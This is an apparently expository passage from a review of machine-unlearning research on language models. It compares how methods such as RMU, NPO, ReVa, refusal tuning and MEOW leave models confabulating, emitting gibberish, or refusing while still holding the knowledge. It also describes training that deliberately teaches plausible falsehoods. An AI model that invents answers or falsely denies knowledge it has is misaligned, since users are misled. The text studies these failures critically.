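Yuan and colleagues concluded that resembling the reference model is not a good enough goal. They warned that readers might believe an invented answer. The person who had asked to be forgotten might also question whether the falsehood came from the unlearning or from an ordinary weakness of the model, and the company could face a lawsuit over it. They recommended that a model avoid the subject or show that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues later included this in a definition of honest unlearning, which requires a model to consistently acknowledge its ignorance of the forget set.

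Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, take the opposite view. Their method works out how training on the forget set alone would change the weights, then subtracts a scaled version of that change from the full model. They acknowledge that a model may give false answers afterwards, but consider this acceptable because the reference model may give them too and because the earlier fine-tuning may be the cause. They still describe refusal as a promising direction for later work.

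*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", defends the same standard on principle. It treats unlearning as a claim that the influence of specified data has been removed, which doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are true. Hallucination is an expected result of missing evidence, and the paper calls it "orthogonal" to the goal of unlearning. The paper accepts that, by the same reasoning, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state a fact if the retained documents also contain it.

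Cho and colleagues go further and count refusals as a failure, since a model that lacked the knowledge would be unlikely to refuse. This follows from the standard, but it depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Theirs had just trained on thousands of questions about invented authors, most of which had specific answers, so it would be expected to give a specific answer about an unfamiliar author too.

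Cai and colleagues' suspicion about fine-tuning is therefore plausible, and it limits what the 74% figure can show. The figure describes a model immediately after TOFU's fine-tuning. A reference model that had also learned to abstain might invent far fewer answers, and an unlearned model that invented 74% would then no longer resemble it.

### Why training and scoring reward guessing

Models often guess outside TOFU too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

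They trace such errors first to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen someone's birthday cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid and false statements. A language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

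$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text. The model sorts birthdays it has never seen no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. False dates far outnumber true ones, so the second term is small. If $\delta$ is small too, nearly every birthday the model states will be wrong.

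A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, because people in that text mostly state birthdays they know. Pretraining rewards close imitation, so it tends to keep $\delta$ small.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts seen once estimates how many the model has never seen. Maini and colleagues expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for information that appears in few documents. Models are most likely to guess at such facts even without unlearning.

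Developers then train the model further, partly to make it more truthful, but the usual benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model guesses among 50 equally likely towns for Oskeld's birthplace, it scores 0.02 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

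Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing among the 50 towns would lose 8.8 points on average.

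Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Evaluation practice has changed only partly since the first version. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists a few benchmarks that now score abstention separately, but notes that researchers still use plain right-or-wrong tests to judge new training methods that reward abstention.

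Human feedback can also encourage a model to invent answers. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that imitates people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

If guessing is partly a trained habit, different training should reduce it. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested this on small Llama and Qwen models. Teaching a model to abstain on questions where an internal signal suggested doubt lowered its hallucination rate. In a smaller control run, extra drilling on the same kind of questions did not. About seven abstentions were useful for each one that replaced a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is not inevitable,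 except in models that have only been pretrained.

### Matching a retrained model or admitting ignorance

If Oskeld's biography is really gone from an unlearned model, "I don't know" is an honest answer about her, but it doesn't match a reference model that names a town. Some methods are designed to make the unlearned model name towns as often as the reference does, which brings it closer to matching but misleads the user. The unlearned model can be honest and match the reference only when the reference abstains, which depends on how the developer trained the reference model and not on the unlearning method.

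A count of false answers therefore can't show how much harm unlearning has done. If a model invents answers to 80 of 100 forget-set questions and a reference model that never learned the facts invents answers to 74, most of the 80 are to be expected, and the extra six might be damage. Even equal counts wouldn't prove the models behave alike, because unlearning can also suppress guesses a never-taught model would make. In Cho and colleagues' test, the reference gave "a professional videographer" a probability of about 0.30. After NPO, the unlearned model gave it a probability of around $10^{-11}$, and one of that model's replies began "Being an electrician is a profession that values discipline" before turning into gibberish.

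Cho and colleagues measured such differences by sampling 100 answers per question from each of the unlearned and reference models, then computing the probability each model assigned to the other's answers. All five methods they tested produced models that differed more from the reference than separately trained reference models differed from one another. Gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, moved the model further from the reference as unlearning continued.

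## Nine unlearning methods compared on biology questions

Cho and colleagues could compare unlearned models with a reference model because repeating TOFU's fine-tuning takes little compute. An ordinary chat model that has learned hazardous biology rarely has such a reference, because producing one would mean identifying the relevant papers and pretraining the model again without them. Gu and colleagues use a standard that needs no reference. Under it, an unlearned model should respond that it doesn't know, and should keep doing so when a user asks again. They tested nine unlearning methods against this standard on WMDP's biology questions, which makes theirs the most direct test so far of how models answer questions about hazardous knowledge after unlearning.

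Their definition of honest unlearning requires the model to stay as useful and as honest as before on the retain set. On the forget set, it must have lost the knowledge, acknowledge this and answer consistently. They count an answer about forgotten material as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the knowledge, fabricates an explanation or a substitute fact, or admits uncertainty but drops the admission after a rewording or a mild follow-up. TOFU's reference model, which usually invented answers about authors absent from its training data, would fail this standard even though it had not undergone unlearning.

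### The models and the methods

Most of the results come from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. Gu and colleagues also name Llama 3 8B as a test model, and an appendix table reports results for an eight-billion-parameter model, which is labeled Llama 3 in the caption but Qwen3 in the text beside it. That table covers only five of the nine methods and omits RMU, so all of the study's RMU results come from Zephyr.

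The nine methods fall into three families:

- *Scrambling activations or flattening probabilities.* This family contains RMU, a variant called BLUR that tries harder to protect the retain set, and entropy maximization.
- *Gradient ascent.* Here the researchers tested gradient ascent with a retain loss (GradDiff), NPO, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and versions of GradDiff and NPO that add a technique for making unlearning harder to reverse.
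- *Refusal training.* The only member is IDK+AP, a form of "I don't know" tuning that Yuan and colleagues proposed.

The refusal method needs questions and answers, but WMDP's biology forget set is plain text. Gu and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to turn the texts into questions, aiming for about 10,000, and paired each question with one of ten refusals. The two refusals they quote express unwillingness to discuss biological weapons rather than a lack of knowledge, so this version of "I don't know" tuning trains the model at least partly on policy refusals.

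### How they counted refusals

The central measure is the *rejection rate*, the share of forget-set questions to which the model replies with a refusal or a statement of uncertainty. The researchers gave each model about 1,200 WMDP questions in open-ended form, with and without an instruction to refuse if unsure. A program then searched each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer", and for single words such as "sorry" and "unclear". To check the program, they had GPT-4.1-mini label 4,000 replies from four methods. By those labels, 87.6% of the replies the program flagged were refusals, and the program found 90.6% of all refusals. It also flagged 2.3% of the non-refusals.

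After each refusal came a follow-up: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to reply yes or no. The researchers counted a refusal as stable if the model said yes or refused again. Multiplying the two shares gives the rejection rate after two rounds:

$$\text{refused in both rounds} = \text{refused at first} \times \text{share of refusals that hold}.$$

For example, a model that went through RMU and then "I don't know" tuning refused 63.41% of the questions at first and 26.17% in both rounds, so the share of refusals it repeated was $26.17/63.41 \approx 0.41$. Out of 1,200 questions, the model refused about 761 at first, then repeated 314 of those refusals and dropped the other 447.

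| Zephyr-7B after | Refused at first (%) | Refused in both rounds (%) | Refusals that held (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.85 | 1.53 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 14 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 76 |
| Entropy maximization | 3.58 | 3.10 | 87 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" tuning | 63.41 | 26.17 | 41 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 75 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 98 |

ReVa is the researchers' own method. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

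The follow-up shows only whether a model keeps its claim of ignorance. A model that replies "No" withdraws that claim without answering the biology question, so we can't tell whether it would go on to give a correct answer or a made-up one. A model that tends to agree would also look very stable.

### RMU did not add abstention

Zephyr refused 1.85% of the 1,200 questions before unlearning (about 22) and 1.36% after RMU (about 16). The program mistakenly flags 2.3% of ordinary replies as refusals, which is more than either rate, so we can't tell from these data whether RMU reduced refusals, or even whether either model truly refused anything. But RMU did not noticeably increase abstention. The 14% in the table's last column is based on about 16 replies, too few for a reliable estimate. Gu and colleagues report that models unlearned with methods from RMU's family or the gradient-ascent family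 rarely refused, even when told to refuse if unsure.

Zephyr already had a habit of answering questions it couldn't answer. Before unlearning, it scored 64.70% on the multiple-choice version of the biology questions. Suppose that it either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options. The share $k$ that it knew then satisfies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.647,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.53$. So Zephyr lacked the answer to nearly half of the questions and refused about 2% of them. The estimate is crude, but its main errors make Zephyr look more knowledgeable than it was, since a model can often rule out a wrong option, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. This is the tendency to guess that Kalai and colleagues trace to pretraining and benchmark scoring. RMU greatly increased the number of biology questions that the model could not answer and left the tendency to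 answer them alone.

RMU did well by other measures. Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.5, and it answered 1,597 questions correctly on a general-knowledge set, compared with 1,591 before. In an earlier version of the study, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Gu and colleagues compared eight methods and judged RMU the closest to honest unlearning, but they noted that RMU models struggled to express their lack of knowledge. The version published in July 2026 keeps that criticism and adds ReVa as a remedy.

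### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

Gradient-ascent models appeared to admit ignorance much more often when "I don't know" was one of the options. Gu and colleagues added it to each multiple-choice question as a fifth option, E, and counted how often each model chose it. As a control, they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. If a model chooses E to express ignorance, it should choose E often when the option is "I don't know" and rarely when it is the weather sentence.

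Before unlearning, the 8B model behaved roughly this way, choosing "I don't know" on 12.14% of questions and the weather option on 2.36%. Those rates were 71.01% and 71.12% after NPO, and 57.17% and 57.23% after SimNPO.

The version of NPO built to resist reversal scored 57.14%, or four sevenths, on both. Four of the seven question formats label the options with capital letters. The reported standard deviation across formats, 49.49 percentage points, is what would result if a model always chose the last option in four formats and never in the other three. The simplest explanation is that this model printed a capital E whenever that was one of the labels, regardless of the option's content.

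To remove the advantage of always being last, the researchers placed the extra option at random among the five positions and tested Zephyr again.

| Zephyr-7B after | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose the irrelevant sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 9.87 | 3.69 |
| "I don't know" tuning (IDK+AP) | 22.36 | 19.61 |
| RMU | 18.32 | 15.51 |
| GradDiff | 19.71 | 17.88 |
| NPO | 19.24 | 17.65 |
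| SimNPO | 20.77 | 19.87 |

With five options, chance is 20%. A model that always picks position E would also score 20%, so the fall to that level is consistent with a fixed preference for one position. Before unlearning (first row), Zephyr chose "I don't know" more often than the irrelevant sentence by about six percentage points. The gap was under three points for every unlearned model. On this test, the original model was the most responsive to what "I don't know" means, though only weakly.

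The first-token probabilities behind these choices fit the same explanation. GradDiff and NPO models put most of their probability on a few odd tokens, whereas the highest scores after RMU looked much like the original model's. GradDiff and NPO models are therefore statistically confident, but in meaningless tokens. This isn't confabulation, because confabulation requires a false claim that a reader could believe.

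These models had also lost much more than biology knowledge. On Zephyr, four of the five gradient-ascent methods left exactly 53 of the original 1,591 correct answers on general knowledge, and the models never followed the instructions on a set of commonsense questions. The four identical totals look more like a floor in the scoring than 53 surviving facts. Only SimNPO left a usable model, with 1,332 correct answers. Gu and colleagues had downloaded all five models ready-made, so the results partly reflect how aggressively other developers had trained them. Milder training can have a different result. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss produced fluent sentences with the wrong names.

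Gradient ascent nearly eliminated refusals by the 8B model. Before unlearning, the model refused 5.92% of the biology questions, or about 71 out of 1,200. It refused 0.21%, or two or three questions, after GradDiff or NPO, and none after the other two gradient-ascent methods. A model that prints repeated symbols can't refuse, which may explain most of the drop. But after GradDiff, the model still followed instructions on 89.8% of the commonsense questions, so a general inability to reply doesn't fully explain the drop in that case.

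### Refusals in front of intact knowledge

"I don't know" tuning had the opposite result. The 8B model's multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.09% to 70.70%, while its refusals rose from 5.92% to 15.01%. The tuned model maintained only 35.46% of its refusals in the follow-up, compared with 94.12% for the original. The tuned model therefore refused about 5.3% of the questions in both rounds and the original refused 5.6%, so the training had added only refusals that disappeared when the user asked again.

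On Zephyr, the method again produced many refusals while accuracy stayed high. It also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, with success on the commonsense questions falling from 99% to 26.6%. Gu and colleagues call this kind of rejection "shallow and deceptive". "Shallow" fits the evidence well, but "deceptive" fits only the replies that claimed ignorance, not those that declined to discuss weapons. The rejection rate counts both kinds of reply together.

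The same ambiguity affects the result for RMU followed by "I don't know" tuning. RMU had already removed most of the measured knowledge, so an admission of ignorance would usually have been true, yet only 41% of the refusals held. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal training produces a surface habit. They may well be right, but the follow-up question is whether the model is sure it doesn't *know*, and a model that had declined on policy grounds could answer "No" without contradicting itself.

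Chen and colleagues warn that if developers check only whether the target answer has disappeared, unlearning can leave a model that confabulates or one that refuses to answer but still has the knowledge. In Gu and colleagues' results, RMU is at risk of confabulation, while IDK+AP clearly keeps the knowledge and refuses to answer. Neither accuracy nor the rejection rate alone would have revealed both problems.

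### ReVa trains towards an admission of ignorance

In ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, Gu and colleagues replace RMU's random target vector with one that they record while a model is about to say that it doesn't know.

To obtain this vector, they wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as the number of neurons in the brain of a named private individual. They gave these to a model already trained with RMU, with strict instructions to admit ignorance. They recorded the activations in every layer at the last token before the reply, then averaged each layer's activations over the 20 questions. ReVa's forget loss is RMU's with the random vector replaced by the average for a chosen layer, and a heavily weighted retain term again holds activations on harmless text steady. Training took about six minutes on two GPUs, whereas IDK+AP took three and a half hours.

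Applied after RMU, ReVa raised Zephyr's rejection rate from 1.36% to 60.86%, and the model refused again at the follow-up in three quarters of those cases. Applied after BLUR, ReVa led the model to refuse 63.00% of questions in both rounds. The RMU version scored 30.56% on the multiple-choice biology questions, not far above chance, and gave 1,592 correct answers on general knowledge. It had therefore learned to refuse biology questions without refusing everything else.

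The order of the two steps was essential. When the researchers skipped RMU and applied ReVa to the original Zephyr, accuracy stayed at about 64.7% and the rejection rate reached only 2.43% at the best-performing layer. They call this superficial refusal, although the model hardly refused at all.

In a longer test, they kept asking paraphrased follow-up questions for five rounds. The rejection rate fell each time:

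| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused (%) | 63.98 | 51.52 | 41.20 | 31.78 | 25.49 |

By the fifth round, the model was giving some other kind of reply to three quarters of the questions. Gu and colleagues claim only to have slowed this decay. They don't report whether those replies were true, invented or incoherent, which would matter more than the rate to a user who presses for an answer.

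ReVa's admissions of ignorance also barely carried over to multiple-choice questions. The model chose "I don't know" on 7.18% of them according to one table and 3.18% according to another, and it chose the irrelevant sentence on 3.50%. When the researchers showed the model its own choice and asked again, it kept the same letter only 36.39% of the time, compared with 86.50% for the original model. Random choice among five options would give 20%. So a model can refuse in conversation and still guess inconsistently on multiple-choice questions.

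The researchers also credit ReVa with improving honesty on retained knowledge, but neither of the two gains they report is good evidence about confabulation. In the first test, the model answers a commonsense question and then says whether its own answer was reasonable. The share of yes replies rose from 87.88% to 91.00%, but a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. The second test starts with worked examples in which the right option is always A, then measures how much of its accuracy the model keeps on questions with a different answer. That score rose from 53.37% to 71.37%, but resisting a misleading pattern is a different skill from admitting ignorance.

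ReVa's refusals are honest only if RMU has removed the knowledge. ReVa's loss moves the model towards "I don't know" on any text that resembles the forget set, whether or not the model has the knowledge to answer a particular question. If RMU has only made the knowledge hard to reach, ReVa has trained the model to deny having it. Gu and colleagues say they did not extensively study how well the unlearning resists relearning, in which further training brings the knowledge back.

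### How many of the other answers were inventions

RMU's rejection rate is 1.36%, but the remaining 98.64% of answers can't all be assumed to be confabulations. They could be correct, vague, fabricated or incoherent, and Gu and colleagues count none of these separately in the main text or the appendix. Their evidence that RMU models make things up consists of illustrations, chiefly the false description of the painkiller Vioxx, which show that confabulation can happen but not how often.

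The nearest published count suggests that noise is common. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues released. The researchers used keywords from the biology corpus to build 105 harmless questions that a general model should be able to answer, and had a language model grade each reply from 1 to 10. No reply got the lowest grade before unlearning, but 45.7% did after RMU. The researchers describe such replies as typically incomplete or gibberish. When asked how virology relates to other sciences, for example, the model produced disconnected fragments with stray brackets and symbols. The researchers also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and 98.7% of the replies to those questions got the lowest grade. That figure is not a rate for ordinary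 use, because the search selected questions for failure.

Ko and colleagues also graded the 105 replies from 1 to 5 on separate qualities. With RMU, average accuracy fell from 4.85 to 2.96 and average fluency from 4.83 to 2.89. This suggests that RMU did not mainly produce fluent falsehoods, because fluency would then have stayed high. Some individual replies may still have been fluent and false. The questions also covered only harmless topics related to the forgotten material, and replies about the hazardous material itself could be better or worse formed.

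A small change in the prompt can cause the breakdown. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked several unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. The RMU model correctly answered chlorophyll, but it wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question had a preface that mentioned biosecurity. The gradient-ascent model printed stray symbols even without the preface. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.4% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, when a WMDP example came before each question. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) also found that RMU's text about the removed topics was less fluent than text from the paper's own method.

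The same kinds of method have produced both gibberish and false claims outside biology. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of historical events and of sensitive episodes in the lives of public figures. When asked about a well-known incident involving a pop singer, their GradDiff model listed abuse allegations and their NPO model named a different scandal. Both answers were wrong. An RMU model made to forget the Challenger disaster repeated the word "Answer" when asked a spelling question about the word "Challenger". Peleg and colleagues attribute both the gibberish and the harmful falsehoods to the methods' lack of control over what the model says instead. These examples also don't show how often each failure occurs.

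The mix of gibberish and readable false answers may depend on model size. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single benchmark, and both of their models are small by current standards. The two models differed even before unlearning, with refusal rates of 1.85% and 5.92%. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* reports that its method needs an extra loss term to keep smaller models fluent about erased topics, but not larger ones. If the same holds for RMU, a larger model that has lost the knowledge would produce less gibberish, and more of its answers would be readable but false unless it had also learned to abstain.

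## Methods that put plausible alternatives in place of facts

Some unlearning methods train the model towards a replacement answer, whereas gradient ascent, NPO and RMU leave that answer unspecified. The replacement is either something the model might plausibly have said without the fact or a statement that the developers know to be false. A model that makes things up after this training is therefore often doing what it was trained to do.

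### Answering about Harry Potter as about anyone else

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from a Llama 2 chat model's knowledge. They found gradient ascent unpromising, partly because it also damages the model's ordinary language and partly because the model switches to the next most likely answer. Lowering the probability of "Ron" as one of Harry's two best friends, for example, would only raise the probability of "Hermione".

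They asked instead what a model that had never seen the books would predict, and called this the "generic prediction". To approximate it, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions typical of the books, each with a neutral substitute. Harry became Jon, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that tokens specific to the books got higher logits in the copy. Let $v_{\text{sub}}$ be the original model's logits for a passage with the substitutes in place, and $v_{\text{copy}}$ the copy's logits for the unaltered passage. The generic logits are

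$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{sub}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{sub}}),$$

with $\alpha = 5$. The token with the highest generic logit became the training target for the unaltered text. The model therefore learned to continue a sentence about Harry Potter roughly as it would continue one about Jon. The substitutes did most of the work. Without them, the method failed even on the prompt about Harry's best friends.

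A language model that knows nothing about a person named Jon will still continue a sentence about him. After training to replace facts with plausible alternatives, one model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave his best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon". It also placed Snape in the sitcom *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. Over 120 training steps, the probability that the model would follow "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

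Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's answers by how much familiarity with the Harry Potter books they showed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts, but an invented biography counted as a success, just as "I don't know" would have. They also found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, so the answer contained both a trace of the books and a confabulation.

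Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for further traces of Harry Potter in it. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reported that removing Harry Potter was harder than they had claimed. They also doubted that the method would work as easily on textbooks and other non-fiction, which contain fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. Hazardous biology is material of this kind, and a biological mechanism has no substitute as obvious as "Jon" is for "Harry".

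### Averaging over twenty names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept the name swap but counted fabrication as a failure. One of their five criteria, "hallucination avoidance", requires a model to admit that it doesn't know instead of making something up about the person. They needed this criterion because their other scores didn't penalize invention. Under the judging instructions, GPT-4 could give a fluent false answer full marks for both privacy and response quality.

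Their test used 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities because facts about them appear in too many documents. GPT-4 wrote questions from each person's page, and the researchers kept the 476 that Llama 2 could already answer. The model had learned these facts in pretraining, unlike the details of TOFU's fictional authors.

One of the 100 people to be unlearned was Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian. The researchers replaced his name in a passage with another, such as Paul Marston, and told the model to continue the passage using its knowledge of Marston. They then changed the name back in the model's predictions. Without this last step, the trained model can generate text about the wrong person. When the researchers skipped it after replacing Dany Robin with Donald Trump, the model gave Trump's name when asked for her birth name.

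They repeated the procedure with $N$ different names and averaged the results:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's distribution with the $i$-th name, after the researchers changed that name back to the original. They then trained a second copy of the model to imitate the average of these distributions.

Averaging over several substitute names can lead a model to say it doesn't know instead of inventing an answer. Suppose a developer applies the method to Maren Oskeld with 20 substitute names. Under each name, the model gives a different town a probability of 0.60 as the birthplace, and gives "I don't know" 0.04. With one name, the favourite town is 15 times as likely as "I don't know". In the average over 20 names, each of those towns has only about $0.60/20 = 0.03$, while "I don't know" still has 0.04 and is now the most likely reply.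 Liu and colleagues report that replies such as "I don't know" emerged in their experiments as averaging flattened the distribution. They trained the model only on Wikipedia pages, but the tendency carried over to questions.

With 20 names, they report, the model responded to over 90% of the questions by indicating that the information was unavailable. An appendix gives a lower figure of 84%. The charts in the main text rescale each criterion so that the best method scores 100, which may explain the difference. The appendix also gives scores for other methods:

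| Method | Judged "information unavailable" (%) | Response quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 names | 84 | 0.86 |
| One name | 82 | 0.63 |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | 49 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 32 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent | 69 | 0.01 |

The *Who's Harry Potter?* row comes from Liu and colleagues' own version of the method, which used only the name swap.

The last row shows a weakness in the measure. The gradient-ascent model's quality score of 0.01 means that nearly all its replies were nonsense, yet the judge put 69% of them under "information unavailable". The only other category required a specific answer. Some of the abstentions in the other rows may therefore be noise too. The figure for 20 names is more believable because those replies also scored well on quality. A second flaw is that the judge was told to count replies saying the person does not exist or is fictional as "information unavailable",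 even though such replies are false when the person is real.

The models gave different answers about Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet. The *Who's Harry Potter?* model called him a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer who lived from 1684 to 1743. The one-name model called him a Swiss-Italian physician. The 20-name model apologized that it couldn't find any information about him and suggested that the name might be misspelled.

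Averaging adds only two percentage points in the table. Most of the gain over *Who's Harry Potter?* came from other changes, such as restoring the original name. Liu and colleagues report a clearer benefit from averaging when the model had to forget only two people. They ran that test 30 times for each number of names, and the model fabricated less as the number of names rose.

On TOFU, however, the one-name version came closer to the retrained model. With 20 names, the model gave true and false answers similar probabilities, while the retrained model had stronger preferences, as expected from a model that guesses. A developer's choice of $N$ therefore partly determines whether the model imitates a retrained one or admits ignorance.

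The abstention also seems to be more than a habit of refusing to share intact knowledge. Liu and colleagues scored how well each model withheld the facts, from 0 to 100, and repeated the test under two jailbreaks. The 20-name model's score fell from 86 to 76 under the more damaging jailbreak. The score of a model they had only told to act as if it didn't know the people fell from 83 to 5.

### Fabrication at partial strength

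Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, measured fabrication on TOFU more directly. They gave GPT-4 the original fact and the model's reply, then asked whether the reply contained the fact in any wording (*reproduction*) and whether it gave plausible but incorrect information (*hallucination*).

Their own method, attention shifting, trains small added modules that reduce the attention the model gives to words carrying facts. They compared it with several others, including ULD, which trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its logits from the main model's. Evelyn Desmet, one of TOFU's invented authors, was born in Brussels. Asked about her birthplace, the models replied as follows:

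| Method | Reply |
|---|---|
| ULD | "Evelyn Desmet was born in London, England." |
| NPO with a retain loss | "everybody." |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | A fragment about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth" |
| Attention shifting | "Nobody knows." |

Attention shifting had reproduction and hallucination rates of 0% on the original questions, but its hallucination rate was 5–7% when the researchers reworded the questions or added noise. ULD had elevated rates of reproduction and hallucination, as did IHL, another method that works on the probabilities of particular tokens. Gradient ascent and NPO brought back some of the knowledge and had higher hallucination rates when combined with a retain loss.

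The methods ranked very differently on forget quality, which compares a model's truth ratios with those of a retrained model. With five authors to forget, ULD had the best score, 0.89, and attention shifting scored 0.17, lower than every other method tested except one version of gradient ascent. Tan and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, reject the goal of resembling a retrained model where a refusal or a minimal answer would be better. ULD's high score is to be expected, because a retrained TOFU model usually gives false answers like ULD's answer about London. But attention shifting's score is also above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test did not detect a difference between a retrained model and one that replies "Nobody knows".

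ULD may also have left more of the original knowledge in place. The tokens the model was meant to forget stayed out of its top five predictions only 47% of the time, compared with 97% for attention shifting. Tan and colleagues give no figure for a retrained model, which would also rank some of the right tokens highly by guessing. They ran ULD without its usual data preparation, so it might do better with it.

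The 0% hallucination rate depends on a generous reading of "Nobody knows". Unlike "I don't know", it is a claim about the world, and it is false in TOFU's world because Desmet's biography gives her birthplace. It is less misleading than naming London, but a reader who believed it might stop looking for the answer. The same model gave replies closer to noise than to an admission of ignorance, such as "blank." when asked about Desmet's genre and "nobody." when asked about the themes of another author's books.

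Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of their method, and the results show how closely fabrication depends on it:

| Attention removed from fact-bearing words (%) | Fall in overlap with the true answers (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69 | 62 |
| 40 | 73 | 59 |
| 60 | 87 | 61 |
| 80 | 90 | 48 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 |

At the weaker settings, the model had lost enough to get the facts wrong but could still write a sensible sentence about an author. Zare Zade and colleagues' experiment with blurred attention had suggested that such a stage exists. Even with 80% of the attention removed, nearly half of the replies were fabrications. The fabrications disappeared only at 99%, the setting the researchers used for their main results, where the model barely answered. Changing how many words the method targets had a similar effect. The hallucination rate was 65% when the method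 suppressed a fifth of the words in each example, and zero when it suppressed three fifths.

Tan and colleagues say that their method changes behaviour and may leave traces of the knowledge inside the model.

### Training on inverted facts

Some developers train directly on falsehoods instead of estimating what an ignorant model would say. In *MEOW*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several "inverted facts" that contradicted each answer in the forget set. They selected some of these based on how well the target model already reproduced them, then trained that model on the selection with ordinary fine-tuning. They reasoned that a model exposed to many conflicting versions of a fact would become less certain and forget the original.

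They call the intended result "soft unlearning", in which the model gives incorrect but understandable answers. They contrast it with "hard unlearning", which includes "I don't know" as well as blank and nonsensical replies. In their view, hard unlearning would make a general-purpose chatbot much less pleasant to use.

The loss has the same form as the one for "I don't know" tuning, with a false answer in place of the refusal, but it affects the true answer differently. "Maren Oskeld was born in Aarhus" matches the true sentence up to the birthplace. Training on it raises the probability of Aarhus at the point where the model would have output Tromsø, so the probability of Tromsø must fall there. Training on a refusal may not have this effect. If a developer trains equally often on Aarhus, Bergen and Odense, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one third and Tromsø has zero.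 Long enough training would therefore lead to over-suppression.

MEOW did very well on forget quality. The table gives the scores for Llama 2 after forgetting three different shares of the fictional authors in TOFU. DPO trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know" to the true answers.

| Method | 1% of authors | 5% of authors | 10% of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEOW | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
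| NPO with a retain loss | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

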